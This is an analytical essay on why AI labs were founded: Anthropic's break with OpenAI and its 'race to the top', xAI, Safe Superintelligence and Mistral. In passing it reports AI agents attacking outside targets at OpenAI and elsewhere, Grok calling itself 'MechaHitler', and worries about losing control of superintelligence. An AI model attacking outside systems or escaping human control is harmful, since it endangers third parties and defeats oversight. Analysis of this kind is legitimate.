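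The court did not decide between them. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims, saying that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, which she adopted. The verdict form asked only about the time limit, so the jurors "sidestepped" the questions about the founding mission (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

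So there is no ruling on what OpenAI's founders promised in 2015, or on whether the company broke that promise. A ruling would have helped historians, but it would have concerned Musk's donations and the duties of a charity. The court was never asked to decide Altman's original claim that the world would be better off if someone other than Google built AGI first.

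## Anthropic's argument for building at the frontier

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and later led its work on language models. In December 2020 he told the whole staff on a video call that he and six colleagues were leaving to start a lab devoted to safety, which became Anthropic. Its founders did not trust OpenAI with AGI, and a similar distrust of Google had led Altman and Musk to start OpenAI five years earlier.

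### The break with OpenAI

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several former employees said the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some said Altman and Amodei had also clashed personally.

The distrust went back to autumn 2017, when a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies, and eventually governments, to coordinate. Brockman saw a chance to raise money by selling AGI to governments. According to a Wall Street Journal report by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima, he had in mind the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered resigning.

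Kevin Roose of the Atlantic, who interviewed more than 150 people, tells a similar story, which 龙 summarises in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it to them and use the money. This was another argument from inevitability. Amodei rejected it, warning in an email that December that the plan would intensify an arms race and might lead to human rights atrocities. OpenAI told Roose that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* quotes Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time and now at Anthropic, who called the plan "a prisoner's dilemma" that would make it dangerous for any country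 not to pay. The article also reports that the New Yorker found, from documents of the time, that the plan was real. Amodei's email makes it hard to believe that nobody discussed a sale, though OpenAI may never have been close to one.

Amodei also suspected Altman of lying to him about Microsoft's $1 billion investment. He wanted to protect the stop-and-assist clause, the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safer project and help it. The most likely way to keep that promise was to let the safer project buy OpenAI, so he did not want Microsoft to have a veto over a sale. In Roose's account, Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei came to believe that Altman had given in, or had never asked, and had then lied about it. For several years he kept private notes on leadership, trust and decision-making at OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *Almost a sociopathic lack of concern* presents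 them alongside similar complaints from Sutskever. The notes are good evidence that he distrusted OpenAI's leaders at the time, but weaker evidence that his distrust was justified.

Hagey and Jin also describe a fight over power and credit. Amodei felt that Altman played down his role, and he was angry that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without telling him. Amodei also kept Brockman off the language-model project. In 2020 Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it. Daniela called in the executive Altman had named as his source, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied making the accusation. He has since said that he accused them only of political behaviour. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei would call his own proposals the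 morally right thing to do, and that "because of safety" became an easy way to win any argument.

The two accounts differ on what Amodei demanded before he left. According to Hagey and Jin, he insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman. According to Roose, he asked for the safety team to have a veto over product launches, expecting Altman to refuse. He may well have made all of these demands. Reporting to the board and a safety veto would each have given him more power and let him stop a launch he thought dangerous. Much of this detail comes from people who recalled it years later, some of whom still work for one company or the other.

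The fear was probably sincere. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports that before GPT-3's training began, Amodei's team worried that the model might reach AGI, and delayed Microsoft's investment for months. GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI, but the team had this worry before they had a company of their own to promote.

None of this settles whether a new lab was the right remedy. In 2019 Amodei considered moving to DeepMind, until Jared Kaplan, a physicist working with him, suggested that they gather the people who cared about safety and start a company. Altman later went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. The founders negotiated a few weeks in which they could recruit OpenAI's staff, and nearly a dozen people left with the Amodeis. OpenAI therefore lost some of the employees who worried most about safety. Founding Anthropic may have made OpenAI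 less careful, which complicates any comparison between a careful Anthropic and a careless OpenAI.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo distinguishing "market" companies, which sell products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mixture was 75% public good and 25% market. In 2021 he imagined a lab of about 50 people and expected AGI to cost about $10 billion, though a research lab that small had no obvious way to raise that much. Nolan reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees and had ended its first day on the stock market worth about $1.76 trillion.

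### The case in "Core Views"

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) first argued that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, "perhaps in the coming decade". The computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. In 2019 several of the future founders had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its developers make it larger and train it on more data. Models had since overcome some obstacles that looked serious that year, such as logical reasoning. Training a model still cost far less than building the Hubble telescope, so companies could spend much more. Anthropic conceded that this picture might be wrong and that its own work might bias it, but thought the picture more likely right than not.

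The forecast has held up well. In June, Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over four years, models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He expected another year or two of scaling to bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

But how much computing power goes into AI depends on what companies choose to buy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because money determines how technologies develop and regulation changes what is profitable. Anthropic's founders also helped create the trend they described. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal paper arguing that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale, and his team then trained GPT-3, which showed others how far scaling could go.

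Anthropic answered in 2023 that it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected, not the ones it hoped for. In his June essay, Amodei added that safety advocates had struggled to persuade most policymakers while AI still looked like the latest consumer app. That was probably true in 2021, and it is a good reason to think one small group could not have stopped the trend. It is a weaker reason to join in, because such a group may still be able to speed the trend up.

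Anthropic also wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It compared the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. People overseeing a system more capable than themselves would be in the novice's position.

This belief is awkward for a company that builds such systems, because if nobody knows how to make them safe, a careful lab doesn't either, and its good intentions may not help much. Anthropic replied with three scenarios. If safety is easy, the company's choices matter less. If it is hard but solvable, the right research could prevent a catastrophe, and Anthropic hoped to have the most effect in this scenario. If it is impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to prove that safety is impossible and warn others.

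Anthropic's approach is a reasonable way to plan under uncertainty, but it commits the company to more than it may have intended. Anthropic wrote that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, and that it should always act as though it might be in the worst case unless it has enough evidence that it isn't. To follow this rule, it needs good evidence of safety before each large step, and the absence of a visible disaster is not enough. Its later Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs, was an attempt to put this into practice.

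By November 2026 Amodei sounded more confident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed people could build AI safely and that the right choices could make the risks "very small". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe it, because the strategy makes sense only if careful work is enough. Amodei had earlier put the chance of a "very, very bad" outcome at 25%, according to 凤凰网. The two statements are consistent if he thinks the right choices would work but doubts that everyone will make them.

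### Whether safety research needs a frontier model

Anthropic said that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier systems, and it gave four arguments for that need. First, the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Third, researchers need to see how safety methods behave as models grow. Fourth, if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will have to come from large models.

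In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not coherently act in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

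The comparison supports the claim that researchers need capable models. But if the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about these dangers, then working on such models was a poor reason to found a lab in 2021. Amodei could answer that Anthropic needed those years to build its methods and staff so that it would be ready when better models arrived. This is plausible, since an experienced research group takes time to assemble. But then the early case for the lab depended less on what it could learn right away than on whether it would still be careful and near the frontier several years later.

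The four arguments are also about access to frontier models, which doesn't require owning one. A safety researcher could work inside a company that has such a model, as Amodei's team did at OpenAI, or study it from outside by agreement. Amodei now wants frontier companies to give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has, including to their training processes. If outsiders can examine a model that closely, they can do much of the work that Anthropic said it had to build models to do.

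Anthropic still has a reasonable reply. In 2021 no company offered outsiders that kind of access, and a company that grants it can restrict it when the findings become embarrassing. Some experiments also require researchers to change how a model learns, and the model's owner may refuse to fund them. Anthropic also argued that research isn't enough, because somebody has to build the findings into real products quickly. So the case for having one's own model is fairly good as long as the existing owners are unhelpful, but it gets weaker as they become more open, which Anthropic is campaigning for.

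Anthropic's argument is also a case for staying close to the frontier, which is different from leading it. In 2023 the company worried that cautious researchers would only ever work on systems "far behind" the frontier. At first it acted accordingly. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began releasing it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field.

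### The bet and the race to the top

"Core Views" is mostly about research and says less about how one lab might influence the others. It does suggest that safety work that made models more valuable might encourage other developers to invest in safety. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, gives a shorter version of the company's whole case. Anthropic acknowledges there that it may be developing one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet on our part" rather than a contradiction. It believes that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground".

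Anthropic was more careful than Altman had been in 2015, because it wrote "if". But its phrase about ceding ground suggests that the frontier has a limited number of places, so that a careful lab keeps a careless one out. Anthropic joined OpenAI and Google at the frontier without displacing either. The bet can therefore succeed only if Anthropic changes how its competitors behave or makes discoveries that they use. Most of the people who would suffer if it failed had no say in whether to make it.

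In his November essay, Amodei explained how Anthropic is supposed to influence other AI companies through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic shows that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. It publishes its safety techniques, which competitors can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, and sometimes customers and good press, so companies without similar practices are at a disadvantage. It also publishes detailed analyses of AI's risks so that the public can better oversee the industry. If this works, Amodei wrote, the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

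His main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job because Anthropic is known for some good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because many separate decisions add up to pressure that nobody has to organise.

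This is believable, since frontier labs compete hard for a small number of people. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection of his own recruiting, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The method also works best for practices that candidates can see and care about, and they can't see much of what makes a lab safe. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in, which would mislead the other company about how important the practice is. Candidates also choose a lab because it has the best model or the fastest-rising shares. If they give those reasons to the companies they reject, they encourage those companies to go faster.

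Competing on safety also gives a company a reason to portray its rivals as dangerous. Hagey and Jin report that people inside Anthropic describe its brand as the "healthy alternative", and that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. Such comparisons may shame a competitor into improving, but may also make its leaders less willing to adopt anything that would look like admitting Anthropic was right.

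Amodei wants the race to the top to change how every company builds AI, which a lab might do without ever being first. He insists that thephrase does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His aim therefore differs from Altman's early plan to reach AGI before Google.

### Whether influence needs the lead

Amodei admits "a real tension here". He says the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull the others up with more force, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, imperfectly and with many mistakes. In a footnote, he adds that the method still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

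Mowshowitz bases his main objection on that footnote. As he reads the essay, Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a poor trade because the standards at the "top" are still badly inadequate. If a lab can influence its rivals in the same way from second place or a tie for first, he sees little reason to accept the drawbacks of leading.

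Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and that it has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and that the incentives reward winning it.

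A stronger reply is that a lab cannot easily aim only to match its rivals, as OpenAI found in 2017, and must also persuade investors to fund the attempt. But if that is right, a lab that plans only to stay near the frontier should expect to end up competing for the lead, and its founders should count the resulting acceleration as a likely downside from the beginning.

Influence on policy depends even less on being first. In June, Amodei listed what safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly pushed for: transparency laws, limits on chip exports and better data on AI's effects on work. Many of those advocates had no lab. A frontier company can tell legislators things that outsiders don't know, and legislators may listen to it more readily. But they also have good reason to wonder whether it wants rules that suit its own business.

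### What failure would look like

Amodei's standard, that the world should be safer with Anthropic than without it, is the right one, but nobody can observe the world without Anthropic. Some observable outcomes would still count against the strategy. If rivals copied Anthropic's products and speed but not its safety practices, its influence on their safety would be weak. If Anthropic dropped its own practices because rivals had not adopted them, competition would be lowering Anthropic's safety standards instead of raising theirs.

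Amodei has also written that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". But Anthropic itself would decide whether it believed this. In 2023 it warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and it now has shareholders and thousands of employees who would lose a great deal if it stopped. The promise would be more credible if people outside the company could judge whether AI could still be built safely. The embedded evaluators that Amodei now supports might eventually be able to do that.

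Some former allies have lost confidence in Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler was reporting other people's opinions, and they may name a company simply because it is ahead of the others. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters in November. In Roose's account, Daniela Amodei also asks whether the company might accidentally make things worse, and whether it understands safety as well as it thinks it does.

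In September, Amodei concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. He has since asked for laws to that effect. This suggests that competition for recruits and reputation has not restrained the industry enough by itself, although Amodei does not treat it as a failure of the race to the top, and public advocacy was always part of the plan.

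### From OpenAI to authoritarian states

When the founders left OpenAI in 2020, they had it in mind as the rival. Amodei had long worried that Altman would end up controlling the most powerful AI, according to 凤凰网, and some of Anthropic's staff joked that Amodei had "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's nickname. In "Core Views", Anthropic warned that competitive races could lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy systems, but did not single out a rival.

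By autumn 2026, the rival was often a foreign government. In September, Amodei wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November, the first reason he gave for ruling out a halt was the danger of authoritarian states building AI. This change in the public argument alters what it can justify, but the change was not necessarily opportunistic, since Amodei had considered leaving OpenAI in 2017 over the idea of selling AGI to Russia and China.

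The danger from China may be a reason for the United States to keep building AI, but it is a much weaker reason for Anthropic to exist. If Amodei and his colleagues had stayed out, OpenAI and Google would still have been building AI in America. To use China to justify founding Anthropic, Amodei would have to argue that Anthropic increases America's lead. It probably does, but by advancing the frontier, which he considers a drawback when he discusses the race to the top.

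He can answer that a larger lead gives democracies more time to be careful. In his September essay, he argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). This is coherent, provided that somebody uses the lead for safety instead of trying to extend it.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he argues that Amodei never shows how a Chinese lead would become military domination. A country might lead in model benchmarks, robotics, cyber defence or manufacturing without leading in the others. Turning a better model into drones still requires finding minerals, building factories and training engineers. An advantage may also disappear when the other side releases its next model. These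 are good questions, but a government sometimes has to take precautions before it has precise answers.

He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when discussing China. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei worries first that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and fears military domination if they avoid those risks. But his claim that US companies are more careful is hard to accept. In the same essay, he describes how OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets and admits that similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

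A large lead could also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Mowshowitz shares Amodei's view that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

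The race to the top was designed for rivals like OpenAI, which recruits from the same pool of researchers as Anthropic and sells to the same customers. A Chinese project with state backing faces much less pressure from those researchers and customers, although it can still read Anthropic's published research. For China, Amodei relies instead on limiting its access to advanced chips and on negotiating over safety where each government can verify the other's compliance.

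## The same reasoning in later labs

Two of OpenAI's founders later started competing labs. Musk launched xAI in July 2023, and Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Both had helped create OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google with AGI, and both left after disputes over who should lead it. Founders elsewhere also worried about concentrated power but said much less about accidents.

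### What Musk told OpenAI's staff in 2018

Musk had wanted to compete with DeepMind without OpenAI for years before xAI existed. Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and is now its "chief futurist", testified in Oakland on 13 May 2026 about a 2018 meeting where Musk told 50 or 60 employees, almost the whole staff, that he was leaving the board. According to Local News Matters, Musk said that Tesla planned to speed up its own AI work and might recruit engineers whom OpenAI also wanted, which would create a conflict of interest. Achiam said Musk also told them that he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own.

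Several safety staff worried about what would happen if Musk started a race to develop AGI. Achiam told him that a race was an "unsafe proposition", because people knew so little about AGI that it would be reckless to build it without first making sure it was safe. Musk became defensive and called him a "jackass". At the next staff meeting, colleagues gave Achiam a small trophy with a golden jackass and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

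Achiam was recalling a conversation from eight years earlier, and he admitted under cross-examination that he had held OpenAI shares worth more than $10 million. But his account fits Musk's emails from early 2018, in which Musk predicted certain failure against Google, and OpenAI's earlier report that Musk meant to build a competitor himself.

The employees were asking whether another entrant would do more harm than good. OpenAI, like Musk, was trying to overtake DeepMind, but in Achiam's account the employees asked this only about Musk's plans.

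### A pause letter and a new company

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter urging AI developers to pause work on their most advanced systems for six months. The same month, he incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada, as BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported from state filings.

In April, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google but then stopped paying enough attention to it. He said it was now a closed, profit-seeking company in which Microsoft had a very strong say. That left OpenAI with Microsoft, and Google with DeepMind, as "the two heavyweights". According to TheWrap, he said he would create another option, although he was starting very late.

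On 12 July, the day he announced xAI, Musk told two members of Congress that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* reports that he had therefore decided to "grow an AI in a good way".

In a talk two days later, Musk made the argument in almost the same form as Altman had in 2015. Hawley's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* gives the fullest account of the talk. Musk said AGI was going to happen, so he could either be a spectator, with little influence on the outcome, or a participant, who could create a competitive alternative that was "hopefully better" than Google DeepMind or OpenAI and Microsoft.

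Musk's signing the letter and founding the company are compatible if he expected the letter to fail, or if, as a latecomer, he hoped the leading labs would pause while he hired people. His public statements don't settle which it was. He announced xAI before the six-month pause would have ended, though he had no model to pause at that point.

Musk's claim that a pause was unrealistic needed more support than he gave it. People often argue that China would not stop, but Musk himself said he thought China would be open to an international framework. He said he had warned senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence could displace the Communist Party, and that the argument seemed to resonate. Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, doubted that any such fear would slow China's efforts. If Musk was right about China, he was unusually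 well placed to help arrange the pause he said he wanted.

Musk also favoured regulation, but he suggested that policymakers first spend a few years learning about the technology. In the same conversation, he predicted that superintelligence would arrive in five or six years, so his plan would have left the government little time for oversight before then.

### A curious AI instead of a nonprofit

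Musk still believed that AGI was coming and that it mattered who built it, but his reason for thinking his own lab would do better had changed. In 2015 he had looked for the opposite of Google and settled on an open-source nonprofit. In 2023 he founded xAI, a company that would sell products. It began as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but dropped that status in 2024. Musk told his audience that xAI was free of the market incentives that "push companies in questionable directions" because it was not publicly traded.

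At the trial, Musk had to explain why xAI was not a charity. He said for-profit companies "can be socially beneficial", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). This is true, but OpenAI could say the same about its own for-profit company.

The AI itself was also meant to be different. Musk said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking", because such a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. He argued that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting than people. He preferred this approach to programming in a fixed morality, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use and because he thought the system could flip to the opposite morality.

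A curious AI would not necessarily treat people well. Biologists find mice interesting but sometimes harm the ones they study. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, was reminded of a short story in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Choosing curiosity as an AI's main value is also a value judgement, so someone must still decide whose judgement to use. A developer who does not know how to give a system reliable moral values may not know how to make it reliably curious either. A week before Musk announced xAI, Sutskever and his OpenAI colleague Jan Leike had written that nobody had a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI.

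Even if Musk's theory were right, it would be a weak reason to found a lab. He could have published it, paid for experiments and tried to persuade existing labs to use it. He needed his own lab only if they would not listen, which he seems to have assumed. Lincoln Daily News' *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla* notes that he had accused companies such as OpenAI and Google of developing AI without considering the risks to humans. xAI did take some outside advice on safety from Dan Hendrycks, its adviser at launch, who directed the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

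Musk's argument about power was better. He did not want a "unipolar world" in which one company dominated AI, and he said that competition "makes companies honest". A third strong lab does make dominance by the first two less likely. But if competition is good in itself, a founder has no reason to ask whether his lab will make the others speed up. OpenAI's safety staff had raised this concern with Musk in person in 2018, and he did not address it in 2023.

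A third lab is also a weaker check on concentrated power if one man controls it. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders asked Musk what would happen to the company if he controlled it and died, and that Musk said he might pass it on to his children. Altman calls this a "hair-raising moment" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Altman was a defendant describing an opponent, but Musk's own emails include his demand for initial control of OpenAI.

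### Musk's case in 2026

Musk's lawyers wanted an expert witness at the trial to discuss the risk that AI would cause human extinction, and OpenAI objected. Judge Gonzalez Rogers limited the testimony and said she found it "ironic" that Musk, despite these risks, was "creating a company that's in the exact space".

The judge was deciding how much an expert could say, not whether xAI was a good idea, and the case ended because of a time limit. The irony doesn't refute the founders' argument either, since that argument works only if the danger is real. Founders can fear extinction and build AI to prevent it without contradicting themselves. But the greater the danger they describe, the better their reasons must be for thinking that their own company reduces it.

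Musk gave his reasons at two staff meetings in August 2026, after SpaceX had bought xAI. He told staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just acquired, that people would inevitably be unable to control AI one day, and that SpaceX therefore had to build AI before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if the loss of control is inevitable, it should not matter who builds the system first.

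Musk had an answer, though Landymore does not mention it. In a video of a SpaceX staff meeting, released on 12 August, he said that nobody could have absolute control over an AI far more capable than people, but its makers could give it good values, as parents do with a gifted child. This was a central reason why Grok, the company's AI model, had to succeed, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克内部放话：5年内AI将占SpaceX价值99%* (2026). On this view, it matters who builds the AI because it keeps the values its builder gave it after the builder loses control.

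The argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on Musk's ability to choose and instil those values. He told staff that SpaceX would train Grok on all the company's data, and that an AI raised by aerospace engineers would have sounder values. He gave little reason to think that a model would learn good values from engineering records. Grok's history is not encouraging either, since it called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). A company that intends to give up control of a superintelligence needs to be much better at choosing and instilling values than one that expects to be able to correct its system later.

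Musk's aim had also changed, as Sutskever's had in 2017, from providing a counterweight to taking the lead. In 2023 he offered a third option so that neither of two giants would dominate, a role a lab can fill from third place. By August 2026 he was saying that SpaceX had to be first.

Other motives were probably involved. Fortune also reported that Musk wanted to be around to see advanced AI even if it proved bad for humanity, which is similar to Hinton's remark about the prospect of discovery.

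SpaceX has not taken the lead. Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind competitors and that he was not used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. He also renamed an internal chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times report relayed in Ehsan (2026), *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for compute, the computing power that AI requires, and Google pays it about $800 million, although either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. When the Anthropic deal became public in May, it was worth $1.25 billion a month and covered data centres that Musk had built to train Grok. He responded that he would "never give up", according to The Standard.

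So a company that Musk founded as an alternative to Google DeepMind now supplies Google with computing power. Even if Grok never catches up, founding xAI has added data centres that the leading labs use to train and run their own models. Some of these might have existed anyway, because Google and Anthropic could have paid other companies to build them.

xAI has also lost its protection from market incentives. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and is now a publicly traded company. The AI unit took the name SpaceXAI in July, and in October Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). According to Ehsan, Musk told staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks".

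### Safe Superintelligence and commercial pressure

Sutskever helped remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, then regretted it and voted to bring him back. According to Wang, Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he saw as Altman's deception and poor management, and that he thought Altman's conduct was bad for safe AI development. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced a new lab with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher.

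In its launch statement, Safe Superintelligence called building safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time". The company said it would work directly towards this, with no other goal or product. It planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It said its business model would insulate safety, security and progress from "short-term commercial pressures", so that the company could "scale in peace".

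The founders named no rival and did not say that anybody else would build superintelligence. But they promised to work without product cycles, which suggests that they had OpenAI in mind. They probably also assumed that others were working toward it, since a lab that cared only about safety and expected no competition would have little reason to go as fast as possible.

If safety really had to stay ahead, the promise of speed would matter less, because the company would slow down whenever safety lagged. But the statement set no test for whether safety was lagging and gave nobody outside the company a say, so the public has to rely on Sutskever's judgement. Sutskever himself argued against that kind of reliance in 2017, when he and Brockman told Musk that they did not want a structure that depended on one man's assurances.

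Having no customers partly protects a company from commercial pressure, because it does not have to rush out a model when a competitor releases one. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he wanted to stay out of this "rat race". He also argued that although his lab has less computing power than the big companies, it can use all of it for research, because it has no products to run. The Decoder reported that the lab had raised $3 billion.

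Safe Superintelligence could still face pressure from its investors. Hetzner (2024) noted at the launch that it was unclear how the company would pay its bills and earn them a return. By the spring of 2025 they valued it at $32 billion, according to saanyaojha, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*. Only superintelligence, or a widespread belief that the company is close to it, could justify such a price for a lab with nothing to sell. If the company missed a research goal, it could not live on sales as a lab with products can. It would have to ask investors for more money, and a frightening or impressive result would be the easiest way to get it. The founders said only that they would avoid "short-term" pressure, which leaves open the possibility of pressure from investors later.

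Competition still affected the company. Sutskever told Patel that Meta had tried to buy it in 2025. He refused, but Gross left to join Meta.

Whether a lab can build superintelligence without adding to the race depends on both the years before it succeeds and what happens afterwards. Until it succeeds, a lab that releases no models and publishes little probably adds less to the race than a more open one. Rivals have no model to match and little research to copy, so Karpathy's objection that a small open lab does Google's research for free doesn't apply. The lab still competes for researchers and money, but $3 billion is small compared with the $74 billion that SpaceX plans to spend on data centres in Arizona and Texas.

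Once the lab has something important, it could start to speed up its rivals. Sutskever believes that making models larger is no longer enough and that AI has returned to an age of research, in which new ideas matter most. He told Musk something similar in 2016, before OpenAI's experiments persuaded him that progress depended on computing power. If he is right this time, a small lab has a chance of reaching superintelligence. But an idea is much easier to copy than a data centre. A departing researcher could take it to a company with far more computers, which could use it on a larger scale. Even a rumour of success might make rivals hurry, and they would have no way to check whether the lab's safety work was ahead of its capabilities.

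A lab that works in secret also gives up the influence that Anthropic hopes to have, because other labs can't adopt safety methods they have never seen. If Safe Superintelligence kept its methods secret and somebody else reached superintelligence first, its work would not have made anyone safer.

Sutskever has since moved away from the original plan. He told Patel that he now thought it more important to release AI gradually, so that people could see what it could do and prepare. He added that the company might abandon its direct route to superintelligence if getting there took a long time. These are good safety reasons, but gradual release would bring customers and provoke responses from competitors, which he had founded the lab to avoid.

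Sutskever has less financial reason than most founders to try to beat OpenAI, the company he left. He testified in May 2026 that he still held a stake in it worth about $7 billion, so he stands to gain a great deal if it succeeds.

### Open models and national rivals

Some later founders objected to the leading labs as a group rather than to a single lab. Three researchers left DeepMind and Meta to start Mistral in Paris in 2023. In a post that September about its first model, the company wrote that open models could offer a credible alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly. Open models are those whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. In an early memo to investors, Mistral had also pointed out that the leading companies were all American and that Europe had no serious contender.

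This revives the argument for many AIs that Altman and Musk made in 2015, but mostly leaves out the fear of accidents. It has one advantage over the versions that Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence rely on, which is that it requires less trust in the founders. If everyone can run the model on their own computers, it matters less whether the people who trained it stay honest, and outsiders can examine it for faults.

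But a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so Scott Alexander's objection still applies to any model that a careless user could do great harm with. This is mainly a problem for open labs that aim for the frontier, because when a lab stays some way behind the leaders, others have already explored what models as strong as its own can do before it releases them.

Openness is also hard to maintain because companies that spend heavily on training want to charge for the result, as OpenAI found before Mistral did. In February 2024, five months after its post about the oligopoly, Mistral kept the weights of its best model private and sold access to it, partly through Microsoft. It released a large open model again in December 2025.

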